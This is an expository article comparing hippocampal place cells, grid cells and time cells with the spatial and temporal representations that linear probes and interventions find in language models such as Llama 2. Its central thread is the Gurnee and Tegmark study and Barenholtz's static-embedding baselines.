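# Maps of Space and Time in Transformers and in the Hippocampus

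## What a cognitive map is and how one is looked for in a network

A cognitive map is an internal representation of how places, events or items relate to one another, and it makes it possible to draw conclusions about things not directly experienced. The American psychologist Edward Tolman made the term famous in 1948, when he used it to explain how rats find their way through mazes. Since the 1970s neuroscientists have associated cognitive maps with the hippocampus, a curled structure deep in each side of the mammalian brain, and with the entorhinal cortex, the hippocampus's main link to the rest of the cortex. Together they make up the hippocampal formation.

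Researchers have recently begun to apply the term to language models. These networks learn only from text, yet one can read a city's position or an event's date from their activations. It is hard to tell whether the brain and these networks are doing the same thing without first settling what counts as a map and what counts as finding one.

### Tolman's rats

Tolman thought that a rat in a maze learns the layout. Most American psychologists who studied learning in the 1940s were behaviourists, who held that the rat learns a chain of responses to stimuli, with reward strengthening each link. Part of Tolman's case came from mazes without reward. In an experiment by Hugh Blodgett that Tolman retold in 1948, some hungry rats found food at the end of the maze from the first day, while others found none for six days. The second group seemed to learn very little until food appeared, but then their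 errors dropped far faster than a slow build-up of rewarded responses would allow. Apparently they had been learning the maze all along but had no reason to show it.

The more famous evidence is a shortcut experiment from 1946. Tolman and two colleagues trained 56 rats to cross a platform and follow a long runway, with several right-angled bends, to a box of food with a lamp behind it. They then blocked the runway and added 18 new paths fanning out from the platform, one of which led almost straight to where the food had been. Of the 53 rats that chose a path, 19 (36%) took that one, compared with about 8% expected by chance.

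Tolman's result has not held up. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) gathered 47 experiments from 13 published studies, including the original, and found shortcutting above chance in only 17% of them. Animals more often picked a path next to the old route (32% of experiments) or showed no preference (26%). Nobody knows why Tolman's rats chose as they did. It has long been suspected that they could have simply headed for the lamp, but rats in later experiments mostly ignored it. They could also have added up their own movements to estimate the direction of the goal. But such estimates are noisy, so the rats should also have often chosen the paths next to the shortcut, and they chose those less often than chance.

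So the experiment that textbooks use to introduce cognitive maps is poor evidence for them. More generally, there are several ways for an animal to reach the right place, or for a language model to answer correctly that Rome is south-east of Paris, and most of them involve no map.

### Cells that fire by place

Another kind of evidence came from electrodes in the brains of freely moving rats. In *The hippocampus as a spatial map*, O'Keefe and Dostrovsky (1971) described 76 units (roughly, single neurons within reach of an electrode) from 23 rats. Eight fired only or mostly when the rat was in one part of a small platform and facing one way. The clearest of the eight also fired only when a hand gripped the rat's back, and it stopped firing when the lights went out. From these results, O'Keefe and Dostrovsky proposed that the hippocampus gives the rest of the brain a spatial reference map.

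*Spatial representation in the hippocampal formation* (Moser, Moser and McNaughton, 2017) calls that a bold claim from what would now be a very small sample. Much better data followed in 1976. Neuroscientists now call these neurons place cells, and they call the region where a cell fires its place field. Different cells have different fields, so an experimenter can work out where the animal is by recording a fairly small number of them at once.

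O'Keefe and the psychologist Lynn Nadel built a theory on these cells in their 1978 book *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map*. They felt that Tolman had used the idea of a map in a "rather loose and ill-defined way". In their summary of the book, O'Keefe and Nadel (1979) define a map as a set of place representations connected by rules that represent the distances and directions between them. They contrast it with two kinds of route knowledge: approaching a cue ("go to the light") and making a movement in response to one ("turn right 90° at the corner").

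Route knowledge and maps differ partly in their frame of reference. If someone walks to the opposite side of a billiard table, a red ball that was to the left of a blue one is now to its right, although neither has moved relative to the table. Route knowledge records positions relative to the walker, while a map records them relative to the table. An animal with a map can therefore use any open route to reach a place it cannot perceive. O'Keefe and Nadel predicted that animals with hippocampal damage would fall back on routes. They also suggested that in humans one hemisphere holds maps of meaning instead of space, an idea that had a lasting influence.

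Hafting and colleagues (2005), in *Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex*, found neurons in that region, now called grid cells, that each fire at many locations. These locations form a regular lattice of equilateral triangles covering the whole floor. Neighbouring grid cells have lattices with the same spacing and orientation, but the corners fall in different places. Landmarks anchor the lattice, yet it persists without them, so Hafting and colleagues suspected that the cells belong to a map based on path integration.

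Path integration means updating an estimate of one's position by adding up one's own movements. *Neural Mechanisms of Self-Location* describes how a gerbil that searches for a lost pup in the dark carries it straight back to the nest. If the experimenter turns the gerbil before the return trip, too slowly for its inner ear to register the motion, it heads off course by the angle of the turn. Errors also accumulate without interference, and hamsters in the dark can no longer head directly home after about three circuits of an arena.

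Grid cells may not supply one coordinate system for the whole environment. Most recordings come from animals foraging at random or surrounded by landmarks. Peng, Throm and colleagues (2025), in *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation*, recorded 931 grid cells in 17 mice that had to find a lever on an arena, press it and return home for food, often in complete darkness. The grid pattern disappeared during the task. A cell's firing map correlated at about 0.81 between two foraging sessions, but at about 0.01 between foraging and homing in the dark.

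The cells still tracked movement, though. On the way home they fired according to the mouse's distance from the lever, as if the lattice had shifted and re-anchored there. The direction they encoded also drifted, and the drift predicted which way the mouse would head. The mice had something closer to a series of local maps than to a satellite positioning system. Any comparison that treats "the brain's map" as a single sheet of coordinates therefore relies on an assumption that is doubtful even for mice.

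Place cells also change where they fire when the surroundings change. Muller and Kubie (1987), in *The effects of changes in the environment on the spatial firing*, recorded them in a grey cylinder with a white card on its wall. Rotating the card rotated the place fields with it. Replacing the cylinder with a rectangular box changed the fields more drastically, in a way called remapping: where a cell fired in one enclosure did not predict where it would fire in the other.

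When the hippocampus remaps completely, the firing patterns of nearby grid cells all shift or rotate together, and two cells that used to fire together still do (Latuske, Kornienko and colleagues, 2018, *Hippocampal Remapping and Its Entorhinal Origin*). These relations between cells survived almost intact even in the homing mice of Peng and colleagues, where the grid cells' lattice had disappeared.

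### What a map has to do

Definitions of a cognitive map vary, but three requirements recur. The oldest is that a map lets the learner make inferences it has never seen confirmed. *Metric information in cognitive maps* counts knowledge of routes as a map when the learner can infer new routes and shortcuts from segments it learned separately. Tolman's fan of paths tested for this ability.

A map's parts must also agree with one another. If Alston is three kilometres north of Brill, and Brill is three kilometres north of Corve, a map must put Alston six kilometres north of Corve, whereas a list of separately memorised facts could put it somewhere else. According to *Unpacking the navigation toolbox*, most investigators agree that a map must at least place many locations on a single coordinate system, so that the animal can compute a path between any two of them.

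Humans may fail this test. In Chrastil and Warren (2014), *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, people explored an unfamiliar environment and then had to find their way to targets. They most often chose routes they had never walked, and they tended to take the shortest one in metres. A map would explain these choices, but the paper shows that a labelled graph, a network of places joined by paths with a local distance attached to each path, would explain them as well. Such a graph supports many new inferences, but its distances need not all fit on one flat sheet. A system can therefore meet one of the first two requirements without meeting the other, and it would be odd to hold a language model to a standard of consistency that people may not meet.

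The remaining requirement is that structure learned in one setting can be reused in another. People would learn new towns very slowly if they had to rediscover in each one that going north, east, south and west brings you back where you started. *Transferring structural knowledge across cognitive maps in humans and models* points out that simple associations between items cannot carry over to new settings, because the structure is tied to the items themselves. Someone who understands families, told that Alice is Beth's mother and Beth is Carol's mother, can conclude that Alice is Carol's grandmother without having met any of them. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) describes building such a map as combining known relational structure with the particulars of the case.

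Remapping suggests how a brain might represent what all rooms have in common separately from what is in each one. Grid cells keep their relations to one another from room to room, so they could encode the common structure. Place cells change between rooms and could record what is where in a particular room. The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, a 2020 model of the hippocampal formation, is built on that division.

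### Inside a transformer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer adjusts them. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. The model uses the final activation to compute a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next, with no separate objective for representing places or dates.

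Within a layer, tokens exchange information through attention. Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating Transformers to Models and Neural Representations of the Hippocampal Formation*, illustrate it with "the cat sat ? the mat", where the network must fill the gap. Three learned matrices turn each token's activation into a query, a key and a value. The network compares the query at the gap with the keys of the other tokens, and takes in most from those whose keys match best. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, the whole operation is

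softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Here QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, and d is the length of a key vector. Dividing by √d keeps the dot products from growing with d. The softmax turns each row of the result into positive weights that add up to one.

Suppose the query at the gap matches keys that mark nouns and verbs, so that "cat", "sat" and "mat" each score 2 after the division and both instances of "the" score 0. If we leave out the gap itself, the softmax raises e to each score and divides each result by their total. The three content words each get a weight of about 0.31, and each "the" gets about 0.04. The gap's new vector is the weighted average of the values, so it comes almost entirely from "cat", "sat" and "mat", and a later step can turn it into "on". In models that write text, each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens.

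Attention by itself doesn't take order into account. Shuffling the words leaves their queries and keys unchanged, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would come out alike. Transformers therefore need a position encoding, a signal that marks where each item belongs. In the original design, the network adds a fixed pattern of sines and cosines, different for every position, to the token's vector. A position encoding could equally mark a position in a room instead of a line of text, and much of the comparison with the hippocampus depends on that possibility.

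Static word embeddings, an older and simpler technique, are a useful baseline for judging maps found in transformers. An algorithm such as word2vec learns one fixed vector for each word from the words that tend to occur near it. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. For example, "Marseille" is close to "Nice" because both appear near "harbour" and "Provence". The vector for "bank" is the same whether the sentence is about a river or a loan. A transformer starts with a similar table of vectors, but its layers then adjust each vector to fit the sentence. If static embeddings already yield a good map of France, finding one in a transformer reveals little about what the layers have added.

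### Reading a network, and changing it

The usual tool for finding a map in a network is the linear probe. To look for geography, a researcher feeds in the names of, say, several thousand cities and saves the activation for each at some layer. These become the rows of a matrix A, and the true latitudes and longitudes become the rows of a matrix Y. The probe is a matrix of weights W such that AW comes as close as possible to Y. Activations often have thousands of dimensions, enough to fit almost any set of targets by accident, so researchers generally use ridge regression, which penalises large weights. It minimises ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖², and the solution is

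W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

where I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The test is how well W does on cities that played no part in the fitting.

The standard measure of a probe's accuracy is R², which is one minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of the true values' squared deviations from their mean. Suppose three cities are at latitudes 40, 50 and 60, and a probe predicts 42, 50 and 58. The squared errors add up to 8 and the squared deviations to 200, so R² is 1 − 8/200, or 0.96. A perfect probe scores 1, one that always predicts the mean scores 0, and one that does worse than that has a negative score.

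A high R² can make a network's map seem more detailed than it is. If the activations recorded only which country a city is in, a probe could still learn a typical latitude for each country and score very well on new cities from the same countries, even though nothing in the network would represent where Lyon is relative to Marseille. Testing on countries left out when fitting the probe would expose this.

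A probe assigns every city a point on a plane, so the distances between its answers are geometrically consistent whatever the network does. That consistency comes from the probe's design and is not evidence that the network's map is consistent. A separate test is needed to check whether the network's own answers about distance and direction agree with one another.

Even a probe that passes all this shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. Suppose a toy network receives a city's latitude and longitude and must answer whether the city is north of the equator. Its hidden layer copies both numbers, and it outputs "north" whenever 1 × latitude + 0 × longitude is above zero. A probe for longitude would score a perfect 1, but the network uses only latitude to answer. Changing the longitude stored for Paris from 2° to 140° has no effect on the answer because the output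 weight on longitude is zero, while changing the latitude from 49° to −49° flips it.

Changing the stored number and watching the output is an intervention. In a real model, the researcher shifts an activation, often along a direction found with a probe, then runs the remaining layers and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Slowly rotating the gerbil is a similar test. It adds a known error to the animal's estimate of its heading, and the same error appears in its path. Neuroscientists can also intervene on the cells directly. In one experiment that Latuske and colleagues review, suppressing part of the entorhinal cortex in mice changed where hippocampal place cells fired.

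Interventions also have weaknesses. If the output doesn't change, the network may hold the same information in a second place that the researcher did not alter. If the shift is very large, it can produce an activation unlike any in ordinary use, and the output may then change only because the network no longer works properly. An intervention is persuasive when its effect is specific. For example, moving a city's stored position eastward should change answers that depend on longitude, and in the right direction, while a random shift of the same size should not.

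## The map of the world in Llama 2

Most of the current argument about maps in language models goes back to *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, in which Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a literal map of the world from Llama 2. Meta released this family of models in 2023, in sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Llama 2 is now far behind the best models, but researchers still reuse the data and disagree about what the result means.

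### From names to coordinates

The world dataset contains the names of 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places whose Wikipedia articles drew at least 5,000 views over three years. Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name through the model and saved the activation of its last token at every layer. Only the last token's activation can depend on the whole name, since the activation at "Los" is the same whether "Angeles" or "Alamos" follows. They then fitted a linear probe at each layer to predict latitude and longitude from the activations, and tested it on names not used in the fitting.

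The probes became more accurate through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. At 60% of the way through the network, R² was 0.881 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.896 for the 13-billion and 0.911 for the 70-billion. Asking for the latitude and longitude in the prompt made little difference, so the model seems to retrieve a place's location whether or not the prompt asks for it. Putting ten random tokens before the name, however, lowered the accuracy.

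Gurnee and Tegmark also tried a more flexible probe, a small neural network with 256 hidden units. It reached 0.926 on the largest model, barely better than the linear probe. They took this as strong evidence that the model stores location linearly, or at least that a linear probe can read it out.

R² was much lower within a single city. For 19,838 schools, bridges, churches and other sites in New York City, it was 0.219 in the smallest model and 0.359 in the largest. Most of these places are obscure, so Gurnee and Tegmark expected a poor result. They noted that the largest model had its biggest relative advantage on this dataset, and suggested that larger models might eventually form detailed maps of individual cities.

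### Coordinates or country labels

Gurnee and Tegmark worried that their probe might be reading country labels instead of positions. They expected Llama 2 to have a separate feature for each country, such as "is in France" or "is in Japan". A probe could then compute latitude as 46 × France + 36 × Japan − 10 × Brazil, with a similar term for every other country.

To test for this, they left out one country at a time, fitted the probe on the rest of the world and used it to locate places in the omitted country. They measured proximity error, which for each place is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position is. Zero is perfect and chance is 0.5. In the 70-billion-parameter model, leaving out the country raised the average error from 0.071 to 0.164. For New York, leaving out a whole borough raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, not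 far from chance.

The probe was clearly worse on unseen countries but still far better than chance. It tended to put a missing country in the right direction relative to the rest of the data, but not in the right location. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model has learned positions in its own coordinate system, which the probe has to convert into degrees. They conceded that a hierarchy of labels could give the same result if it did not follow national borders. For example, if the model has a feature for "is in Scandinavia", a probe fitted without Norway will still put Oslo somewhere near Stockholm.

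These results don't show that the model uses the information, so Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual neurons whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. They found several "space neurons" whose activity tracked the location of cities, natural features and buildings. These neurons are better evidence than the probe in one respect, because nobody trained them on coordinates.

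They then switched off two of the space neurons in the 7-billion-parameter model, one at a time, and looked for the Wikipedia passages where its predictions worsened most. Without the first neuron, the model was worse at completing climate descriptions, such as the code for a tropical savanna after the words "Köppen climate classification". In the worst case its loss rose by 2.1, so it gave the correct token about an eighth of its former probability. Switching off the second neuron made the model worse at predicting "Europe" in sentences such as one saying that Mount Etna is among the tallest active volcanoes there.

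These effects show that the neurons matter for something geographical. But a neuron for "tropical" or "European" would have the same effects, and its activity would also correlate with latitude or longitude. To distinguish a neuron that encodes position from one that encodes such a category, researchers could raise its activity and see whether the model's placement of a city shifts by a corresponding distance. Gurnee and Tegmark did something like this for dates, but they only switched the space neurons off.

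### Cities that appear together in print

Researchers knew long before Llama 2 that text contains geographical information. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) measured how similar the contexts of 50 large American cities' names were in three newspapers. They then used multidimensional scaling, which arranges items on a plane so that similar ones are close together. The two axes of the resulting maps had correlations of 0.29 to 0.61 with true longitude and latitude, depending on the newspaper. Students in Memphis who marked the same cities on a blank sheet did better, with correlations of about 0.8 on each axis when their answers were averaged. The newspaper maps also had no orientation, because similarity alone doesn't determine which way is north or whether the map is mirrored.

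The method works even for fictional places. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (Louwerse and Benesh, 2012) recovered the layout of Middle-earth from how often its cities occur together in Tolkien's books.

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, probed BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, three transformers from the late 2010s, for the coordinates of 3,527 cities. The average errors were between 2,500 and 5,000 kilometres, and word2vec's static embeddings often did best. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute this to the transformers' small size, as the largest had 345 million parameters. They may well be right, but they didn't test static embeddings on their own, much larger set of places.

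In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) represented each place by the average of the static vectors of the words in its name, and used the same kind of probe and the same data split as Gurnee and Tegmark. Three sets of vectors gave R² of 0.50, 0.56 and 0.59. The words that tend to appear near a place's name therefore predict about half of the variance in location, without any network processing the name.

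The names of places further east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the names of places further west have vectors closer to those of "ucla" and "purdue". Similarities to many such words together predict longitude fairly well, even though none of these words specifies a longitude.

Averaged word vectors do not distinguish between places that share a name, such as Washington or Springfield. Barenholtz therefore also tried vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which gives every Wikipedia article one fixed vector based on the words around links to it and on the articles it is linked with. Places that share a name thus have separate entity vectors. The table compares these entity vectors with word averages and two transformers on the same 5,984 held-out places. Pythia-2.8B is an open model trained on much less text than Llama 2.

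| Representation | R² (latitude / longitude) | Correlation within countries (latitude / longitude) | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec word vectors, averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
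| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

The entity vectors match Pythia's R² and come within about 0.1 of Llama's, but their median error is much larger than either model's. Half of Llama's predictions fall within 758 km of the target, roughly the distance from Vienna to Rome, while the entity vectors' median error is close to the distance from London to Istanbul. Pythia has half the entity vectors' median error despite having the same R². R² depends heavily on the largest misses, so two maps with the same score can differ a lot in how well they place a typical town.

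### How much knowing the country explains

Barenholtz's most damaging comparison is with a predictor that uses no language. It is told each place's true country and always answers with the average position of that country's places in the training data. Its R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any Llama 2 model achieved. An R² of 0.91 therefore doesn't require knowledge of where places are within a country. Replacing each of Llama-2-7B's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country improves the score from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and to 0.94 for longitude.

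To test whether the model has information about location beyond the country, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predicted and the true positions, and correlated what was left. Predictions based only on the country would score zero. Llama-2-7B scores about 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, and he describes it as ordering places poorly. Its scores are still far higher than those of the averaged word vectors, which are close to zero.

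I would be wrong to take those figures as the limit of what the activations contain.

 

Nearly all the variance in position lies between countries, so a probe fitted to the whole world improves very little by getting positions within countries right. In a further analysis, Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that a linear map could predict from the country and fitted a new probe to the remainder. Its overall R² was about zero, as expected, but its correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also removing whatever the static vectors could predict lowered these to 0.46 and 0.39. So Llama-2-7B holds a fair amount of information about where places are within a country, and most of it cannot be linearly predicted from averaged word vectors. This information could still consist of finer labels such as "is in Texas", since large countries contribute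 most to a pooled correlation.

Leaving out whole continents is a harder test than leaving out countries, because a missing country usually has neighbours in the training data. Every representation failed this test. Llama-2-7B had an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, both worse than always guessing the average position of the held-out places.

The linear test for longitude is partly unfair, because longitude jumps from 180° to −180° in the middle of the Pacific, and a network that represented the Earth as a globe could fail it. Llama 2 may represent the Earth this way. *There is a globe in your LLM*, a follow-up to Gurnee and Tegmark, fitted linear probes for three-dimensional coordinates to the model and recovered a recognisable globe. But latitude has no such jump, and with Europe left out, the median error in latitude was still 34 degrees, about the difference between Hamburg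 and Mumbai. That counts against a single linear coordinate system for the whole Earth, but not against a patchwork of regional maps, which is closer to what grid cells provided in the homing mice.

Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or something more coherent, and took accurate probes as evidence for the latter. Barenholtz refutes this inference. Static vectors are close to a pure case of word statistics, and they support much of the same decoding, so accurate probes can't settle the question.

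He does not claim that language models lack a model of the world, and he acknowledges that his baseline has limits. Each entity vector is already linked to a specific place, whereas Llama has to infer which place a name refers to. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the test data. The largest transformer he tested has 7 billion parameters, a tenth the size of Gurnee and Tegmark's largest. Comparing what probes can read does not show what a model does with the information.

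### Moving a city

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tested whether models use such a map. They gave GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, prompts that named a city and ended with "is located in the country of". Halfway through the network, they adjusted the activation of the city's last token in small steps so that a probe would place the city closer to its true position or further from it. They then let the remaining layers finish the sentence.

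Moving cities closer to their true positions raised the accuracy of the answers by only 0.0018, while moving them away lowered it from about a half to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already using nearly all the information it had, so its accuracy could fall much further than it could rise. The drop is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because taking eighty steps away from the right answer may simply have broken the network.

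In a more specific test, Chen and colleagues moved GPT-Neo's representation of Tokyo to Buenos Aires. They used a separate classifier, trained to name a city's country from the model's final layer. As expected, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but the shift was too small to change the answer from Japan. Even a larger shift would not resolve the earlier worry, because a direction built from country labels would also move Tokyo from "Japan" towards "Argentina". To distinguish a direction that represents location from one built from country labels, one would have to move a city a short way within its country and check whether answers about its neighbours changed.

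They also found that nonlinear probes clearly beat linear ones on both models they studied, contrary to Gurnee and Tegmark's result on Llama 2. The map may therefore be more linear in some models than in others.

### Newer models

Later models know far more geography, but their fine-grained knowledge still lags behind their coarse knowledge. *GPSBench* (2026) asked 14 models what was at given coordinates. GPT-5.1 named the right country 81.1% of the time and the right city 12.9% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 96.5% and 23.0%. Adding random noise to the coordinates changed the results relatively little, so the models were probably not just matching memorised strings of digits.

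In other cases, models may simply be reproducing memorized coordinates. *The World As Large Language Models See It* (2025) repeatedly asked GPT-4o for the coordinates of a landmark, and the answers were typically off by about 300 metres. No probe on Llama 2 is nearly that accurate. This is probably because the landmark's coordinates are printed in many places, and a model can learn to reproduce them without placing the landmark on any internal map.

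Asking about arbitrary points avoids this problem, because most of them have no name and no page that lists them. Willison (2025), in *How Does A Blind Model See The Earth?*, describes a test in which a blogger called henry gave models a grid of latitudes and longitudes and asked whether each point was on land or water. According to *How Does a Blind Model See the Earth*, henry's own account, the smallest Qwen 2.5 model answered "land" for every point, while a model three times the size began to show a pattern. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers produced one of the better maps. Country labels attached to place names cannot explain this directly, since the prompt contains no names. The models must have some way of getting from coordinates to regions, but the test doesn't show what it is.

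Knowledge of places within cities remains weak in at least some recent models. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked three such models to describe locations in Los Angeles and London, and compared the answers with Airbnb listings. Without further training, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-9B did worse than a baseline that picked a listing at random, and Gemma-4-12B did only slightly better. Some of the models' poor performance may be due to style, because the baseline's answers were themselves written as listings.

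Training on the listings helped, and the results depended on the format of the location. Coordinates written as text worked best for recalling descriptions the models had seen. Digits identify a location well but don't encode which other locations are nearby. For areas missing from the training data, the models did better with a continuous position encoding, which gives nearby points similar vectors.

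A model with a map of the world should also give consistent answers about it, but the evidence that models do so is poor. Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026), in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, asked Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters about pairs of British electoral wards. A model that answers "yes" when asked if one ward is east of another should answer "no" when asked if it is west of it. The models had moderate accuracy on multiple-choice questions but often failed to answer both of these questions correctly. Yet simple classifiers could read the spatial relations from the activations of most of the models, with the Mistral family as the main exception. Supplying measurements in the question did not help. Wards are obscure places and these models are small, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model uses a map just because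 a classifier can read it from the activations.

Interventions on newer models are still rare. In *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026) used prompts that placed a British town a number of miles from a city, and replaced some of the activations with those from a prompt containing "near". In Gemma 2 2B, the replacement had the strongest effect in the early layers, at the last word of the number, such as "hundred". The effect at "miles from" was weaker and more spread out. These results are preliminary, and are better evidence of how the model handles numbers than of how it represents the distance between two towns.

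### Where a city is and where an animal is

A decoder for a rat's place cells produces the coordinates of the rat's current location, and the cells' firing changes as the rat moves, while a probe on Llama 2's activation for "Paris" produces the coordinates of Paris. In Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment, the model has no location of its own. The map they found resembles a gazetteer, the list of place names and coordinates at the back of an atlas.

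Individual neurons in Llama 2 also differ from those in the hippocampal system. Place and grid cells fire at particular spots, while the activity of a space neuron rises or falls with latitude or longitude. Llama 2 may still contain other kinds of spatial neurons, because Gurnee and Tegmark searched for neurons aligned with a linear probe and would have missed one that responded only to places around Lyon. They mention place and grid cells only as a possible source of ideas for future work.

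A fairer comparison is with what people know about places they have never visited, which has some of the same faults. Louwerse and Zwaan recall a classic experiment in which people misjudged whether Reno, Nevada, is further west than San Diego, California. Reno is further west, but Nevada lies mostly east of California, and people seem to have judged by the states instead of the cities. A predictor that uses only a place's country makes the same kind of mistake.

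People may also learn some of their geography from language, as Llama does. In *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022) estimated how far north Italian cities are by comparing the cities' static word vectors with those for "north" and "south". They then showed 43 Italian students pairs of cities and asked which was further north. The true difference in latitude better predicted whether the students were right, but the difference estimated from word vectors better predicted how quickly they answered.

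## Dates and durations compared with time cells and mental timelines

Half of the datasets that Gurnee and Tegmark built for Llama 2 contain dates instead of places, because they wanted to know whether the model has a timeline as well as a map. Such a timeline may not be comparable to time cells, the hippocampal neurons that fire at particular moments within an interval.

A sense of time can mean several things. One is knowing dates. That Cleopatra died in 30 BC is a fact, much like the latitude of Cairo. Another is judging durations, such as noticing without a clock that a kettle has been on for about two minutes. This requires something in the brain that changes while the kettle heats, and time cells help with it. A third is imagining oneself in 1960 and judging that the first moon landing is still nine years away, which requires a timeline with a movable viewpoint. Nearly all the results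 on language models concern known dates and distances along a timeline.

### Deaths, songs and headlines

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled data on 37,539 people who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, 31,321 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and 28,389 *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. They fitted linear probes as they had for places. They also left out one century of deaths, one decade of releases or one year of headlines at a time and tested the probe on the data left out. The errors below are proximity errors, for which chance is 0.5.

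| Dataset | R², 7B model | R², 70B model | Error, 70B model | Error on a missing block, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Release date | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headline date | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Nonlinear probes again did no better than linear ones on the largest model. For headlines, accuracy improved notably when the probe used the activation at a full stop added to the end, perhaps because the model summarizes the sentence there.

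Leaving a century out of the probe's training data barely increased the error, whereas leaving out a country more than doubled it. The century test is easier, though, so its result is weaker evidence for a timeline than it appears. A missing century has neighbours on both sides, and its vocabulary overlaps with theirs. If the 17th century shares some words with the 16th and others with the 18th, a probe will put it between them even if the model has no timeline.

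Barenholtz repeated the year-of-death experiment with static vectors, as he had for places. Averaged word vectors gave R² between 0.42 and 0.57. Wikipedia2Vec's entity vectors reached 0.80 on the people they cover, compared with 0.82 for Llama-2-7B. Their median errors were also close, at 109 years for the entity vectors and 84 for Llama, whereas on places Llama's typical error was less than a third of that of the entity vectors.

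R² here mostly measures how well the century is predicted. A predictor given only each person's century has an R² of 1.00 after rounding, which is almost inevitable over such a long period. If deaths were spread evenly over 28 centuries, differences within centuries would make up only (1/28)² of the variance, or about 0.13%. A high R² therefore does not show whether the model puts Bach's death before Mozart's, which came 41 years later in the same century.

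Barenholtz found that within centuries, Llama's predictions correlate with the true years at only 0.12. Fitting a new probe after removing all information about the century raises the correlation only to 0.13, although the same step helped for countries. Removing what static vectors can predict then lowers it to 0.03. Over all the people he tested, Llama's median error was 95 years, so nearly half of its predictions miss by a century or more.

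One of his tests does favour the transformers. He divided the deaths into five long blocks with equal numbers of people and left out each in turn. The static vectors had negative R², but Pythia-2.8B scored 0.11 and Llama 0.19. These scores are low, but no representation scored that high when continents were left out. The layers seem to add information about the order of eras that extends beyond the dates in the probe's training data.

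Barenholtz did not analyse release dates or headlines. Century labels can't explain those results, because the songs, films and books span only 70 years and the headlines about ten, but other clues could. For example, one headline in the dataset describes "socially distanced" pilgrims arriving in Mecca, and that phrase is enough to date it to around 2020 without a timeline.

The best evidence that Llama 2 uses a representation of dates comes from a single neuron in the 7-billion-parameter model, whose activity correlates with release dates (correlation of 0.77). Gurnee and Tegmark gave the model the title and creator of a famous song, film or book, followed by "was written in 19", so that the next token would show the decade. Fixing the neuron's activity at different values could by itself change the predicted decade for all three works. For comparison, they ran the same test on nine other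 neurons in the layer.

They never tested the space neurons for a specific effect like this. Still, three works is a small sample, and it isn't clear that the neuron encodes a date. In the ten passages where switching it off worsened the model's predictions most, only two of the tokens to be predicted were digits of a year. Most of the others belonged to titles, as in a sentence about the first single from a group's seventh album. The neuron could respond to something like the style of an era in popular culture, which would also shift the model's guess about the decade.

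### Weekdays and months

Days of the week and months of the year repeat, so a straight line would put December and January at opposite ends even though they are next to each other. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that language models arrange both days and months in circles. When they asked a model a question such as which day comes two days after Monday, and moved the starting day to another day's position on the circle, the model's answer tended to change to match. The way people use the names of months can produce such a circle, so it need not come from the network's own computation.

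In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) compared hypotheses about such shapes. Each hypothesis is a formula for how far apart two dates should be. For each one, they fitted a linear projection of the activations to make the distances between dates match the formula, then measured the mismatch on held-out dates.

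For a circle, they express each date as a fraction of the year and let δ be the difference between two dates. The expected distance is

d = 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ))

which is the length of the straight line between two points on a circle of radius one. Mid-January and mid-December differ by 11/12 of a year, so the smaller of δ and 1 − δ is 1/12 and the distance is about 0.52. Mid-January and mid-July are half a year apart, which gives 2, the largest possible distance. If the dates lay on a line, mid-December would instead be almost twice as far from mid-January as mid-July is.

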